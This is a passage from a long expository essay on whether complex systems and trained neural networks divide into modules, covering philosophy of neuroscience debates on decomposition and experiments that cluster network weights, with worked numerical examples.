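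If each added part brings a 1 per cent chance of an interruption, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he begins, while Hora completes nine in ten of her subassemblies. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The correct ratio is closer to 2,000, because Simon counts about five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take all ten. He concludes that complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, and that we should therefore expect evolved systems to consist of subsystems within subsystems.

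The parable gives little reason to expect the same of trained networks. A network has all its weights from the start, and training improves them together rather than assembling and testing small networks before joining them. Nothing in training corresponds to the telephone call that makes Tempus start over.

Simon also considers the explanation that we notice the systems we can understand. If important complex systems exist without this kind of structure, he writes, they may largely escape our observation, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He leaves open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or see it as hierarchic because we miss the parts that aren't. Similarly, if researchers report mainly the parts of neural networks that they manage to understand, networks may look more modular than they are.

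### Decomposition and localisation

Investigators rarely have a complete table of interactions like the one for the cubicles, so they have to discover the parts and their roles by experiment. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson (1993) describe two strategies that biologists and psychologists have used to do this. *Decomposition* is the attempt to distinguish a system's functional and structural components, and *localisation* assigns responsibility for particular functions to particular structures. Both can fail because they assume that nature is to a significant degree decomposable and hierarchically organised, which is sometimes false.

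Research on spatial memory shows how the two strategies work together. Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, draws on the philosopher Carl Craver's account of experiments in which mice learn to find a platform hidden in opaque water. Mice with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region, have particular difficulty learning the route, so researchers assigned spatial memory mainly to that region. But the hippocampus needs to work with areas that handle vision and plan movement to guide a mouse.

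Localising the ability did not explain how the hippocampus stores a route either. Researchers then decomposed the region itself and found that rapid, repeated stimulation of its cells strengthens the connections between them. This helps explain why repeated practice has different results from a single exercise. Blocking one kind of molecular channel in the cells disrupts both the strengthening and the memory.

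Bechtel, in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, explains how such models become more complicated. *Direct localisation* assigns a whole ability to one part. *Complex localisation* divides the ability among several parts and assumes that each part passes its result forward to the next. Researchers then often discover feedback, which allows a system to regulate its own activity. Bechtel and Richardson call the resulting models *integrated systems*.

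Suppose an amplifier has a gain of 1,000, and a second component provides feedback by subtracting a tenth of the output from the input. The total gain is 1,000/(1 + 1,000 × 0.1), or about 9.90. Because of this feedback, doubling the amplifier's own gain to 2,000 raises the total only to about 9.95, yet removing the amplifier leaves no output. Neither experiment alone is enough to work out the amplifier's role. The two components can still be described separately, since one multiplies a signal by 1,000 and the other returns a tenth of the signal it receives. Bechtel similarly says that researchers studying integrated systems assume only that the components have "first-order independence", enough to say which activity each one carries out.

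Bechtel and Richardson classify systems as aggregative, component or integrated, and their component systems are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Schierwagen presents a similar view as a continuum, which he credits to Simon, Wimsatt, and Bechtel and Richardson. He places fully decomposable aggregate systems at one end and integrated systems at the other. He calls integrated systems non-decomposable because the state of almost any subsystem always affects almost every other. This sense of "integrated" is stronger than Bechtel's and would exclude the amplifier with feedback.

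The neural networks of the early 1990s, usually called connectionist networks, seem to have been a difficult case for this scheme. *Discovering Complexity* covers interconnected networks in a separate part, "Emergent Mechanism", after its chapters on localisation and integrated mechanisms. This placement suggests that Bechtel and Richardson regarded such networks as mechanisms, but not as good candidates for localisation.

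One reason for caution, which Schierwagen notes, is that a single function may be spread over many structural parts, and a single part may serve several functions. Both happen in the four-unit network if the parts are its units, but neither happens if the parts are directions in the layer's activity.

David Marr, who studied vision, was more optimistic. His *principle of modular design*, which Keestra quotes, holds that one can divide a large computation into parts that are "as nearly independent of one another as the overall task allows". Marr did not rule out weak interactions between modules, but he insisted that the overall organisation must be modular to a first approximation. His principle is close to near-decomposability applied to computation, except that the task limits how independent the parts can be.

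Keestra objects that Marr may have overlooked how modularity can result from learning instead of being there from the start. On that view, training could produce modules in a network that began without any. But this possibility is not evidence that training has produced modules in any particular network.

### Two criteria for modules

Schierwagen's continuum combines two questions that are worth separating, namely how easily we can divide a system and whether its parts do different jobs. A pile of sand is easy to divide, but no grain has a job of its own. A more useful definition of a modular system combines two criteria, which bring together the ideas of Levins, Simon, Marr, and Bechtel and Richardson but are not a definition that any one of them proposed:

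1. *Differential contribution*: parts of different modules affect the system property in different ways, so exchanging them changes it.
2. *Local relations*: interactions are concentrated inside modules, so one can describe what a module does from its own parts and a small number of inputs from outside.

An aggregate fails the first criterion because none of its parts has a distinct role. A system that is fully integrated in Schierwagen's sense fails the second, and we cannot state the role of any part without describing most of the other parts. Modular systems lie between these extremes. The first criterion still allows exchanges within a module, such as those within one branch of the two-branch amplifier.

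A clock can meet both criteria. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock, whose parts are not interchangeable and must work together in space and time. Many such clocks have one train of gears for the hands and another for the hammer that strikes the hour, each with its own spring. A gear from one train generally cannot replace a gear from the other. The gears within each train drive one another, but the two trains interact mainly when the first releases the second to strike.

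If the system property is the final temperature, the four cubicles meet only the criterion of local relations. They interact almost entirely within their rooms, but the final temperature is the average of the four starting temperatures, 20 degrees. If we exchange the 40 degrees in cubicle 1 with the 18 degrees in cubicle 3, the averages of the two rooms change from 30 and 10 to 19 and 21, but the final temperature is still 20. The verdict would be different if the system property were the temperatures at time 3, because the exchange changes those.

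A small pond with algae, snails, fish and bacteria, with its oxygen level as the system property, could meet only the criterion of differential contribution. The algae produce oxygen in daylight, and the others consume it at different rates. The snails graze on the algae, the fish eat both, and the bacteria live on waste from all of them and release nutrients that the algae need. None of the four populations can take another's place. But if all six pairs of populations interact about equally strongly, any division into two pairs leaves four of the six interactions between the pairs, so no such division concentrates the interactions inside modules.

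Chen and Crilly (2015), in *Modularity and Complexity*, similarly separate structural encapsulation, which resembles the criterion of local relations, from the mapping between functions and structures, which bears on differential contribution. Their framework is meant for fields as different as computer science, biology and economics. They treat interfacing as a further aspect of modularity. In the clock, the interface is the mechanism that releases the hammer's gears on the hour, and an explanation of the clock must cover it as well as the two gear trains.

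## Whether dependence on context defeats decomposition

Many parts of living systems do different things in different circumstances, unlike the gears of a clock, which always do the same job. Some philosophers of science conclude that we cannot explain such systems by dividing them into parts. If they are right, even good experiments will not find modules in any system whose parts behave this way.

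### The holist argument

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, direct the argument at mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. They hold that decomposition and localisation define this kind of explanation. They argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of nerve cells work together, violate both conditions, so supporters of mechanistic explanation must either stretch the concept to cover these cases or accept that there are counterexamples. Their earlier draft (Silberstein and Chemero, 2012) adds that the explanations violate both conditions "on any non-trivial construal".

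The philosopher Daniel Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls this kind of reasoning holist. He finds that it relies on three properties of complex systems:

- Context sensitivity: what a part does can change with events outside it.
- Interactive dynamics: what a part does depends on the timing of its interactions with other parts.
- Network dependence: what a part does depends on the pattern of connections in the whole system.

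Holists accept that brains have cells and regions, and that decomposition explains some simple behaviour. They claim that where these properties are present, the explanation comes from descriptions of the whole network and its changes over time. Silberstein and Chemero apply this claim to cognitive abilities and to disorders such as schizophrenia and autism.

Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, makes the claim about connections more precise by calling a system non-decomposable if the behaviour of any component, even over a short time, depends on the behaviour of many other individual components. This is roughly the opposite of Simon's near-decomposability. One of his examples is a simulated epidemic by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, who arranged people in a ring, connected each person to a few nearest neighbours, and then redirected some connections to people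 chosen at random. A few long-range connections greatly shortened the average path between two people, although most people's contacts still knew each other. These connections also greatly reduced how infectious a disease had to be to reach half the population.

Rathkopf argues that no division of the population into parts could have explained this result. Treating every individual as a part does not simplify anything. The groups of susceptible, infected and recovered people are not independent even briefly, because anyone who leaves one group immediately joins another. Clusters of mutual acquaintances do not work as parts either, because their members' risk depends on whether contacts outside the cluster are infected.

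The argument about clusters is the least secure. Near-decomposability allows weak links between subsystems, so outside contacts do not rule it out. Rathkopf can reply that a weak link can have a large effect, since a single infection from outside may start an outbreak in a cluster that had none. But even if the population lacks nearly independent subsystems, the explanation of the epidemic still involves two kinds of connection with different effects. Connections within clusters tend to lead the disease back to people who have already had it, while long-range connections carry it to new people.

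Rathkopf's other main example is road traffic. The *betweenness* of a road is the proportion of shortest routes, over all pairs of junctions, that include it. In one study of San Francisco and Boston, combining a measure of this kind with the demand for travel on each road predicted traffic better than demand alone. Betweenness is a property of a single road, but calculating it requires a map of the whole city.

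Suppose a town has three junctions on each side of a river, a road between every two junctions on the same side, and one bridge. Nine of the 15 pairs of junctions lie on opposite sides, so the bridge has a betweenness of 60 per cent. If the town builds a second bridge between two other junctions, the first bridge's betweenness falls to 30 per cent, even though the bridge itself has not changed. This figure counts a pair of junctions as half if the routes over the two bridges are equally short.

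Rathkopf claims only that such measures are especially useful where decomposition fails. A measure that depends on the whole network can also be informative about a network that divides neatly, as the town did at first. Its first bridge had a high betweenness because it was the only link between two densely connected halves, which is a clear case of local relations.

### Atomism and contextualism

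Burnston accepts that the three properties are real and widespread. His reply is that they refute only *atomism*, a version of decomposition that combines two conditions:

- Intrinsicality: one specifies the function of a part with limited reference to the system in which it works.
- Priority: one explains the functional properties of the system from the intrinsic functions of its individual parts.

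The definition of intrinsicality includes the word "limited" because every part needs suitable surroundings. A muscle fibre, for example, cannot move a hand without nerve signals and a hand to move. Atomists accept that a change in the surroundings can stop a part from working, but not that it can give the part a different function. Priority also requires investigators to isolate and describe the parts before studying how they interact.

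Together, the conditions imply that each part has one constant function. If a part had several, we would have to refer to the rest of the system to say when it performs each one. Atomism is attractive because a short list of functions could then explain many kinds of behaviour, each as a different combination of those functions.

The holist argument depends on the premise that a system is decomposable only if atomism is true of it. Burnston rejects this premise and proposes *contextualism*, on which a brain is decomposable if it meets two weaker requirements. First, we can specify what function a part performs within a given context. Second, different parts have different functional profiles, meaning that their functions vary in different ways as the context changes.

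The requirement about profiles extends the criterion of differential contribution to several contexts. Neither of contextualism's requirements limits how many other parts a part may interact with, so contextualism has no equivalent of the criterion of local relations. A system could therefore be decomposable in Burnston's sense without having modules.

Burnston's main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as representing motion. Later experiments on monkeys found that its cells also respond to depth. In one study, 94 per cent of the cells responded selectively to both motion and depth. The cells' responses predict the animals' judgements of distance, and electrical stimulation of the area can alter those judgements. The responses to motion and depth are statistically independent, so MT can represent either without the other.

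An atomist might try to cover both functions with a single description, but Burnston replies that one as broad as "processing visual information" would no longer distinguish MT from other visual areas. Nor can MT be divided into a motion area and a depth area if nearly all its cells respond to both. However, the figure of 94 per cent rules out only a division by cells, and leaves open a division by directions in the cells' joint activity, like the one that separated *a* from *b* in the four-unit network.

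MT is also better evidence that a part can have two functions than that a part's function changes. Its cells represent depth whether or not the object is moving, so an atomist who no longer required each part to have a single function could assign MT both functions permanently.

An experiment on the motor cortex provides a clearer case of change. Monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling the activity at an electrode in their brains. The electrode recorded the same cells in both tasks. The cells' firing followed the area's background electrical rhythm in one repeatable way during reaching and in another during cursor control. Burnston concludes that the same cells help to move the arm in one context and the cursor in the other. The interaction between firing and rhythm is dynamic, but we can still say what the cells do in each task.

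For network dependence, Burnston cites studies of memory. Participants drove a passenger from shop to shop in a virtual town and then answered questions about either the distances between the shops or the order of their visits. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, synchronised with frontal and parietal areas at 1–4 cycles per second for questions about distance and 7–10 for questions about order. The researchers also calculated each area's betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other areas in the network. The medial temporal lobe was central in both tasks, while frontal areas were more central for order and parietal areas for distance.

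The researchers used these results to propose a division of labour in which the medial temporal lobe coordinates the rhythm and areas of the cortex recall particular items. So a measure that Rathkopf recommends for non-decomposable systems helped them formulate a decomposition. This decomposition is only a hypothesis about what the areas do, because a central position in a network is not a function and the measurements were correlational.

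### Whether contextualism is too permissive

If a part may do anything as long as we specify the context, it is hard to see what could count against decomposition. Silberstein (2021), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, presents this as a dilemma: mechanistic explanation fails for many complex systems if it requires decomposition and localisation, and becomes "too broad, non-unique or downright trivial" if it does not.

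Describing what ten parts do in three contexts takes at most 30 statements. If each of a million inputs counts as its own context, describing the same ten parts takes ten million. Those statements would technically satisfy contextualism, but they would only record what had happened, and we couldn't use them to predict what the parts would do on the next input.

Burnston already has a partial answer: look for changes of context that leave a part's function the same. MT represents depth in both still and moving objects, for example, so one statement of its function covers both cases. His later paper, *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (Burnston, 2022), gives a fuller answer. It argues that context-sensitivity is compatible with mechanistic explanation if we can discover mechanisms that detect the context and reorganise the system to suit it. The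 investigator must explain how this reorganisation happens and be able to decompose the system within each context.

Burnston illustrates this with Plinko, a television game in which a ball falls through a lattice of obstacles into one of several boxes. He imagines a lever that rearranges the obstacles into corridors and clearings, some of which are hubs with many connections. Pulling the lever changes which paths the ball is likely to take, but ordinary collisions still explain each path, and the lever and its gears explain the layout.

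He then describes similar mechanisms in the brain. In one study, mice had to remember a stimulus, compare it with another after a delay, and lick left if the two matched or right if they did not. Frontal areas might have made the decision and passed it to ALM, a motor area, or ALM might have made the comparison itself. Disabling ALM during the first stimulus or the delay impaired performance, and the longer ALM was disabled, the worse the mice did. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area, impaired performance only when done during the first stimulus. Without ALM, the mice could still make simple associations between a stimulus and a response. The researchers concluded that frontal areas pass on the identity of the first stimulus and that ALM uses it to choose the response.

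In another study of MT, one cell preferred motion up and to the left, and another preferred motion up and to the right. When a monkey had to decide between up and down, the two cells favoured the same answer, and the random variations in their activity became more similar. When it had to choose between left and right, the cells favoured opposite answers, and their variations became less similar. The researchers suggested that signals from frontal areas regroup the cells for each decision, but the correlations do not establish the source of the regrouping.

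The following small network illustrates stronger evidence. It receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, between 0 and 10, and a switch, *c*, set to either 0 or 1. Unit 1 computes *a* − 10*c*, unit 2 computes *b* + 10*c* − 10, and both replace a negative total with zero. Unit 3 adds their activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 3, *b* = 7, *c* = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *a* = 3, *b* = 7, *c* = 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

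Unit 3 carries *a* in one context and *b* in the other, so its function depends on something outside it. But an experimenter can change that function by changing *c* alone, and the change happens through units 1 and 2. Two contexts are enough to describe the network for every *a* and *b*.

This gives contextualism content, because a system can now fail to satisfy it. A system would fail if no identifiable signal controlled the changes in a part's function, if the number of contexts kept growing as researchers tried new inputs, or if all the parts had the same profile. Burnston therefore answers the charge of triviality, provided he treats these outcomes as failures and does not keep adding contexts to avoid them.

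But finding a switch does not show that the parts it rearranges have different jobs. Every obstacle on the original Plinko board deflects the ball in the same way, so even if we can explain how a lever rearranges them, they all do the same job. The evidence is also uneven. The experiment on mice intervened on two areas at chosen moments and found different effects. For large networks of brain areas, Burnston concedes that the explanations are sketchy and do not yet show why a particular reorganisation helps with a particular task.

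Burnston also describes a possible regress, taken from the philosophers Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love. The part that recognises the context may itself behave differently in different contexts, so explaining it requires a further part, and so on. In the small network the regress stops at *c*, which is an input, but in a brain it might continue until it takes in the whole system. Burnston treats this as an empirical question and suggests two things that might stop the regress: quiet periods that reset an area between tasks, and a group of highly connected areas that selects which network becomes active.

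His cases show that the holist inference is invalid, because context-sensitive systems can have parts with identifiable jobs. They do not show that every system is decomposable, and he does not claim that every system is. Finding out whether a particular system has such parts requires studying it.

### Arguments about trained networks

Unit 3 performs the same arithmetic whatever the switch does, and in this sense intrinsicality holds for every unit in a trained network. But a network may contain thousands of units that add their inputs, so describing a unit this way doesn't distinguish its contribution from that of the others. Describing MT as an area that processes visual information has the same problem. The dispute over trained networks is therefore about what a part contributes to a task, and philosophers who favour decomposition have to show more than that each unit follows a fixed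 rule.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by combining decomposition and localisation with systematic experiments. They contrast this with methods that explain one decision at a time, such as LIME, which estimates which features of an input mattered most for a given classification. They think we can anticipate what a network will do in unfamiliar situations only if we know what its components do and how they work together. Those components need not be neurons and may be distributed over many of them. Kästner and Crook want an account of the whole network, but they cite Burnston to support the view that such an account is compatible with studying parts.

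Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and pointing out that the label influenced the decision does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Other work found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake much less surprising.

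This argument concerns differential contribution, since it depends on these neurons doing something that others do not. It would be much weaker if CLIP were just as easy to fool with them silenced. Even if silencing them stopped CLIP from being fooled in this way, that would explain one weakness without showing whether the rest of the network has parts with distinct functions. Kästner and Crook's broader claim is about prediction, and it would be undermined if descriptions of components regularly failed on inputs unlike those researchers had used to find the components.

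Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), makes a similar case for decomposition and localisation and adds *recomposition*, which means building a model of the system from what one has learned about its parts. He agrees that single neurons are often poor units of analysis and considers layers, circuits and patterns of activity as alternatives. In networks that classify images, earlier layers respond to edges and lines and later ones to more complex shapes, so researchers can break face recognition down into recognising features such as eyes, ears and noses.

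Rabiza is optimistic partly because the mechanistic approach has succeeded in neuroscience and brains inspired the design of neural networks. This will not persuade a holist, who denies that the approach has succeeded for the brain's more complex abilities. The pictures of what each layer responds to are better evidence, but a part may respond to eyes without helping the network recognize faces. Rabiza therefore treats such pictures as an incomplete explanation and looks to interventions for evidence about causes.

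His proposal bears on both criteria. If one part detects eyes and another detects noses, they make different contributions. If a *circuit*, a subpart of the network that turns some features into others, needs only a few earlier features, its relations are local. Evidence that each later feature depends about equally on all the earlier ones would count against local relations. Researchers can test the whole account by recomposition, which means building a model from the parts they have described and checking whether it behaves like the original network, including when both are damaged in the same way. Rabiza calls recomposition optional, but it is the step most likely to expose interactions that the description omits.

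Opponents of decomposition could adapt the holist argument to trained networks by claiming that a network's representations are largely global. Individual parts might respond to recognisable features, while the network's knowledge of how those features go together depends on all its weights at once. This would be a failure of differential contribution. If the claim is right, damage to any part should slightly impair everything the network can do, so damage that removed one ability and spared the rest would be evidence against it. A function spread over many units is not necessarily global in this sense, since it may still be possible to remove it alone, as with *a* in the four-unit network.

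A different objection is that the network has parts but no single decomposition is privileged. The four-unit network, for example, divides equally well into *a* and *b* or into their sum and difference. Both descriptions apply on every input, so specifying the context doesn't help choose between them. They attribute different contributions to their parts, so this criterion cannot single out one decomposition as correct. One description would have an advantage if it explained something new more simply. For example, if further training changed how the network handled the difference but not the sum, the division into sum and difference would be more informative.

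Internal components may also be fragmented, with many small pieces each handling a narrow range of inputs where an analyst expected a single mechanism. The four-unit network is a mild case, since unit 1 carries the sum when it is positive and unit 2 carries it when it is negative. Because one rule determines which unit is at work, the two are easy to treat as a single part. With thousands of fragments and no such rule, describing each one's job would come close to the list of ten million statements. Fragmentation counts against differential contribution if the fragments do not combine into larger parts with stable jobs, and against local relations if choosing the right fragment requires information from most of the network. If a component kept the same job on new kinds of input, that would be evidence against fragmentation.

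## Evidence from connections: clustering a network's weights

One unit in a network can influence another only through the connections between them, so if a network has modules with local relations, its weights may reveal them. Several research teams have treated the network as a *weighted graph*, a set of points joined by lines of different strengths, and looked for groups of points with strong lines within each group and weak lines between groups. This applies Simon's idea of near-decomposability to a network's connections.

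### From weights to a graph

Filan and colleagues represent a network as a graph. Each unit, including the inputs and outputs, is a node, and an edge joins two units in adjacent layers if a weight connects them. The strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight, so the graph does not show whether a connection raises or lowers a unit's activation.

Suppose a network has inputs 1 and 2, hidden units 3 and 4, and outputs 5 and 6, with these strengths:

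| | Hidden unit 3 | Hidden unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Output 6 | 1 | 4 |

The *degree* of a unit is the total strength of its connections, which is 5 for each input and output and 10 for each hidden unit. The *volume* of a group is the sum of its units' degrees. If we divide the network into groups X₁ to X_k, the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, is

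n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

where W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated.

A good division puts units 1, 3 and 5 in one group and 2, 4 and 6 in the other. Four connections of strength 1 cross between the groups, and each group has a volume of 20, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Putting units 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in the other is much worse, because the crossing connections have a total strength of 10 and the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1. Dividing by volume discourages trivial solutions, such as splitting off a single unit. Splitting off input 1 cuts connections with a total strength of only 5, but the n-cut is 5/5 + 5/35 ≈ 1.14.

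Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, *k*, gives the probability that a random connection leads out of a randomly chosen group. We first pick the group, with each equally likely, then pick one of its units' connections with probability proportional to strength. (A connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end.) The probability is 20 per cent for the good division and 50 per cent for the bad one.

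There are only 31 ways to divide six units into two groups, so we could try them all. Trying every division is impossible with hundreds of units, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called *spectral clustering*. It gives each unit a number and compares it with the average of the neighbours' numbers, weighted by connection strength. It looks for sets of numbers in which this difference is the same small fraction of each unit's own number.

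Giving every unit the number 1 makes the fraction zero but doesn't separate anything. The next best choice in the example is 1 for units 1, 3 and 5 and −1 for the others. The neighbours of input 1 then average (4 × 1 − 1 × 1)/5 = 0.6, which differs from 1 by 0.4, and the fraction is 0.4 for every other unit too. These sets of numbers are the eigenvectors of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A contains the strengths and D the degrees, and the fractions are its eigenvalues. To find *k* groups, the algorithm takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and groups the units whose numbers are similar, which gives the good division in the example.

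### Clusters in trained networks

In an earlier paper, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) grouped units within each layer. Units in the same layer have no direct connections to each other, so after discarding weak weights, they put units in the same community if they had similar connections to the layers before and after. They tested the method on data from three separate networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. They trained one large network on the combined data, and the method split it into three independent networks. The method still grouped the units almost correctly when up to seven extra bundles of connections linked the three original networks, but not with eight or more.

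Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether networks with clearer communities make smaller errors on new data. On artificial data with independent parts, the correlation between modularity and error reached −0.61 with some settings but was absent with one. It disappeared when the inputs depended strongly on each other, and it was only −0.03 for statistics on Japanese municipalities. The method can therefore recover a separation in the data, but clear communities are not a general sign of a well-trained network.

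Filan and colleagues asked whether networks trained in ordinary ways have clusters. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits, and divided each network into 12 groups. Uneven weights can produce clusters by chance, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled version. They repeated the experiment with *pruning*, which removed 90 per cent of the weights late in training, and with *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. The table gives averages over five networks.

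| Training | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning, with a penalty on the absolute size of weights | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowered it considerably, but lowered the n-cut of the shuffled versions almost as much, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections rather than from how they were arranged. Dropout made the trained networks more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions. The penalty on the size of weights left networks much less clusterable than their shuffled versions.

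The clusters are statistically clear but weak. The n-cut divided by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. Even with dropout and pruning, this share is about 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling and the roughly 92 per cent that would be expected if the connections had nothing to do with the groups. These networks are far from nearly decomposable. The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned networks into two groups instead of 12, none had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions.

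Learning seems to produce the clusters. Networks that memorised 3,000 random images with random labels became more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, but networks that failed to learn a larger random set did not. Relative to shuffled networks, clusters were also clearer when the task was to add two digits shown side by side than when both halves of the image showed the same digit. This fits the idea that separate computations produce separate wiring, but another experiment did not. Filan and colleagues expected a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines to have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either alone, but its n-cut fell between the two.

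Results were mixed for image classifiers with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Small pruned networks of this kind were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Six large networks trained by other researchers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with 4.185 after shuffling. Its low n-cut therefore comes mostly from features that shuffling preserves, including the layout its designers chose.

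### One function, many graphs

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and so have different graphs. If a unit replaces negative total input with zero, we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c* and divide its outgoing weights by *c* without changing the network's outputs.

In the six-unit example, suppose we multiply the incoming weights of unit 3 by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The n-cut of the good division rises from 0.40 to 0.56, while the n-cut of the division that groups units 1, 2 and 3 together falls from 1 to 0.41, the lowest of the 31 divisions. This rescaling changes which groups spectral clustering is meant to find, even though the network behaves exactly as before.

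Filan and colleagues recognised this problem when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, since training could lower the n-cut by rescaling units without making the network more modular. After each training step, they therefore rescaled the hidden units so that each one's incoming weights had the same overall size. This selects one version of the network from those that differ only by rescaling.

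Changes other than rescaling can also alter the graph. The two four-unit networks in the first section give the same outputs, but the one with separate halves has an n-cut of 0, while no division of the tangled one into two groups has an n-cut below 1. A clustering study would find two modules in the separated network and none in the tangled one, even though the tangled one can be divided by directions, so a high n-cut is weak evidence against modules.

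### Whether the clusters do different jobs

A low n-cut can also mislead. Two identical copies of a network with no connections between them have an n-cut of 0, but both do the same job. They meet the criterion of local relations but not the criterion of differential contribution, which requires evidence about function.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, clustered the units of image classifiers by their weights or by the correlations in their activity. They split the clusters by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. One measure was *importance*, the loss of accuracy after removing the group. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, more groups than expected by chance were unusually important. But in 13 of the 20, removing a group found by clustering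 reduced accuracy less, on average, than removing a random group.

Their other measure, *coherence*, is the degree to which the units in a group respond to related things. For each group, Hod and colleagues generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. In 16 of 20 combinations, an average cluster responded more strongly than a random group, which suggests that its units respond to some of the same visual features. The differences were largest for clusters based on correlated activity, but that method partly produces the difference itself, since units that respond together are easier to activate together.

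The groups did not specialise in classes of image. In every combination, removing one of them damaged performance across the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group did. This is evidence against separate "cat" and "dog" modules, but a network could still divide its work in other ways, such as detecting textures in one group and outlines in another. Hod and colleagues accept that their method cannot identify what a group does, and they recommend using it to decide which groups to investigate.

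The results also depend on how similarity between units is defined. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguished *upstream* similarity, or how similarly inputs affect two units, from *downstream* similarity, or how similarly the units affect the output. For example, two units that both detect a vertical stroke are similar upstream, but they differ downstream if one makes the answer "1" more likely and the other makes "8" less likely.

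Lange and colleagues trained 270 small digit classifiers, kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy, and clustered the units in each hidden layer using four upstream and four downstream measures. Measures of the same kind usually agreed about which units belonged together, but upstream measures agreed little with downstream ones. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what the networks learned. The digit task may also have no natural division into subtasks. Even so, an upstream cluster can't be treated as a functional module without checking how its units affect the output.

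Lange and colleagues also tested dropout, which they expected to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many units. It increased modularity more than any other technique they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Filan and colleagues found clearer clusters with dropout. If so, part of the apparent modularity was duplication within clusters, which is not evidence that the clusters perform different functions.

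### When separate wiring leads to separate jobs

Researchers can also impose clusters on a network, rather than look for them in a finished one, and see whether the clusters specialise. In the two-digit experiments by Béna and Goodman described earlier, the groups hardly specialised even when 85 per cent of all connections were inside them. In the most clusterable row of Filan and colleagues' results, only about 30 per cent of connection strength is inside clusters. The comparison is rough, because Filan and colleagues' networks have 12 groups and a different design, but it gives no reason to expect their clusters to specialise.

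Wiring is also only one of several causes. In the journal version of 2025, Béna and Goodman varied the task, the size of the groups and the paths into and out of them:

- When the two digits were strongly correlated, the groups did not specialise, because knowing one digit already said a lot about the other.
- Small groups and few connections between them encouraged specialisation.
- When both groups received both digits, specialisation was weaker. It depended mainly on group size and appeared when one group was too small to recognise both digits.
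- A narrow layer of five units before the output increased specialisation.

Specialisation also changed as a network processed an input, depending on when information arrived and how much could pass between the groups. The same wiring can therefore lead to different degrees of specialisation, so measuring the wiring is not enough to predict function. These are toy networks, and their two sub-tasks are much easier to separate than the tasks of a large model.

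Filan and colleagues made modular wiring part of the training objective by adding a penalty based on the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. In small pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. They had more success when they changed the starting weights, assigning each hidden unit to one of ten groups and strengthening the connections within groups before training. This lowered the n-cut of pruned digit classifiers from 8.88 to 5.75 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it had little effect in convolutional networks.

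In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced a training method, inspired by the brain, that penalises long connections. They point out that rearranging a layer's units, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights, so ordinary training doesn't favour keeping cooperating units together. On simple tasks, their method produced networks with visible modules, including some that reflected the structure of a mathematical formula. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do.

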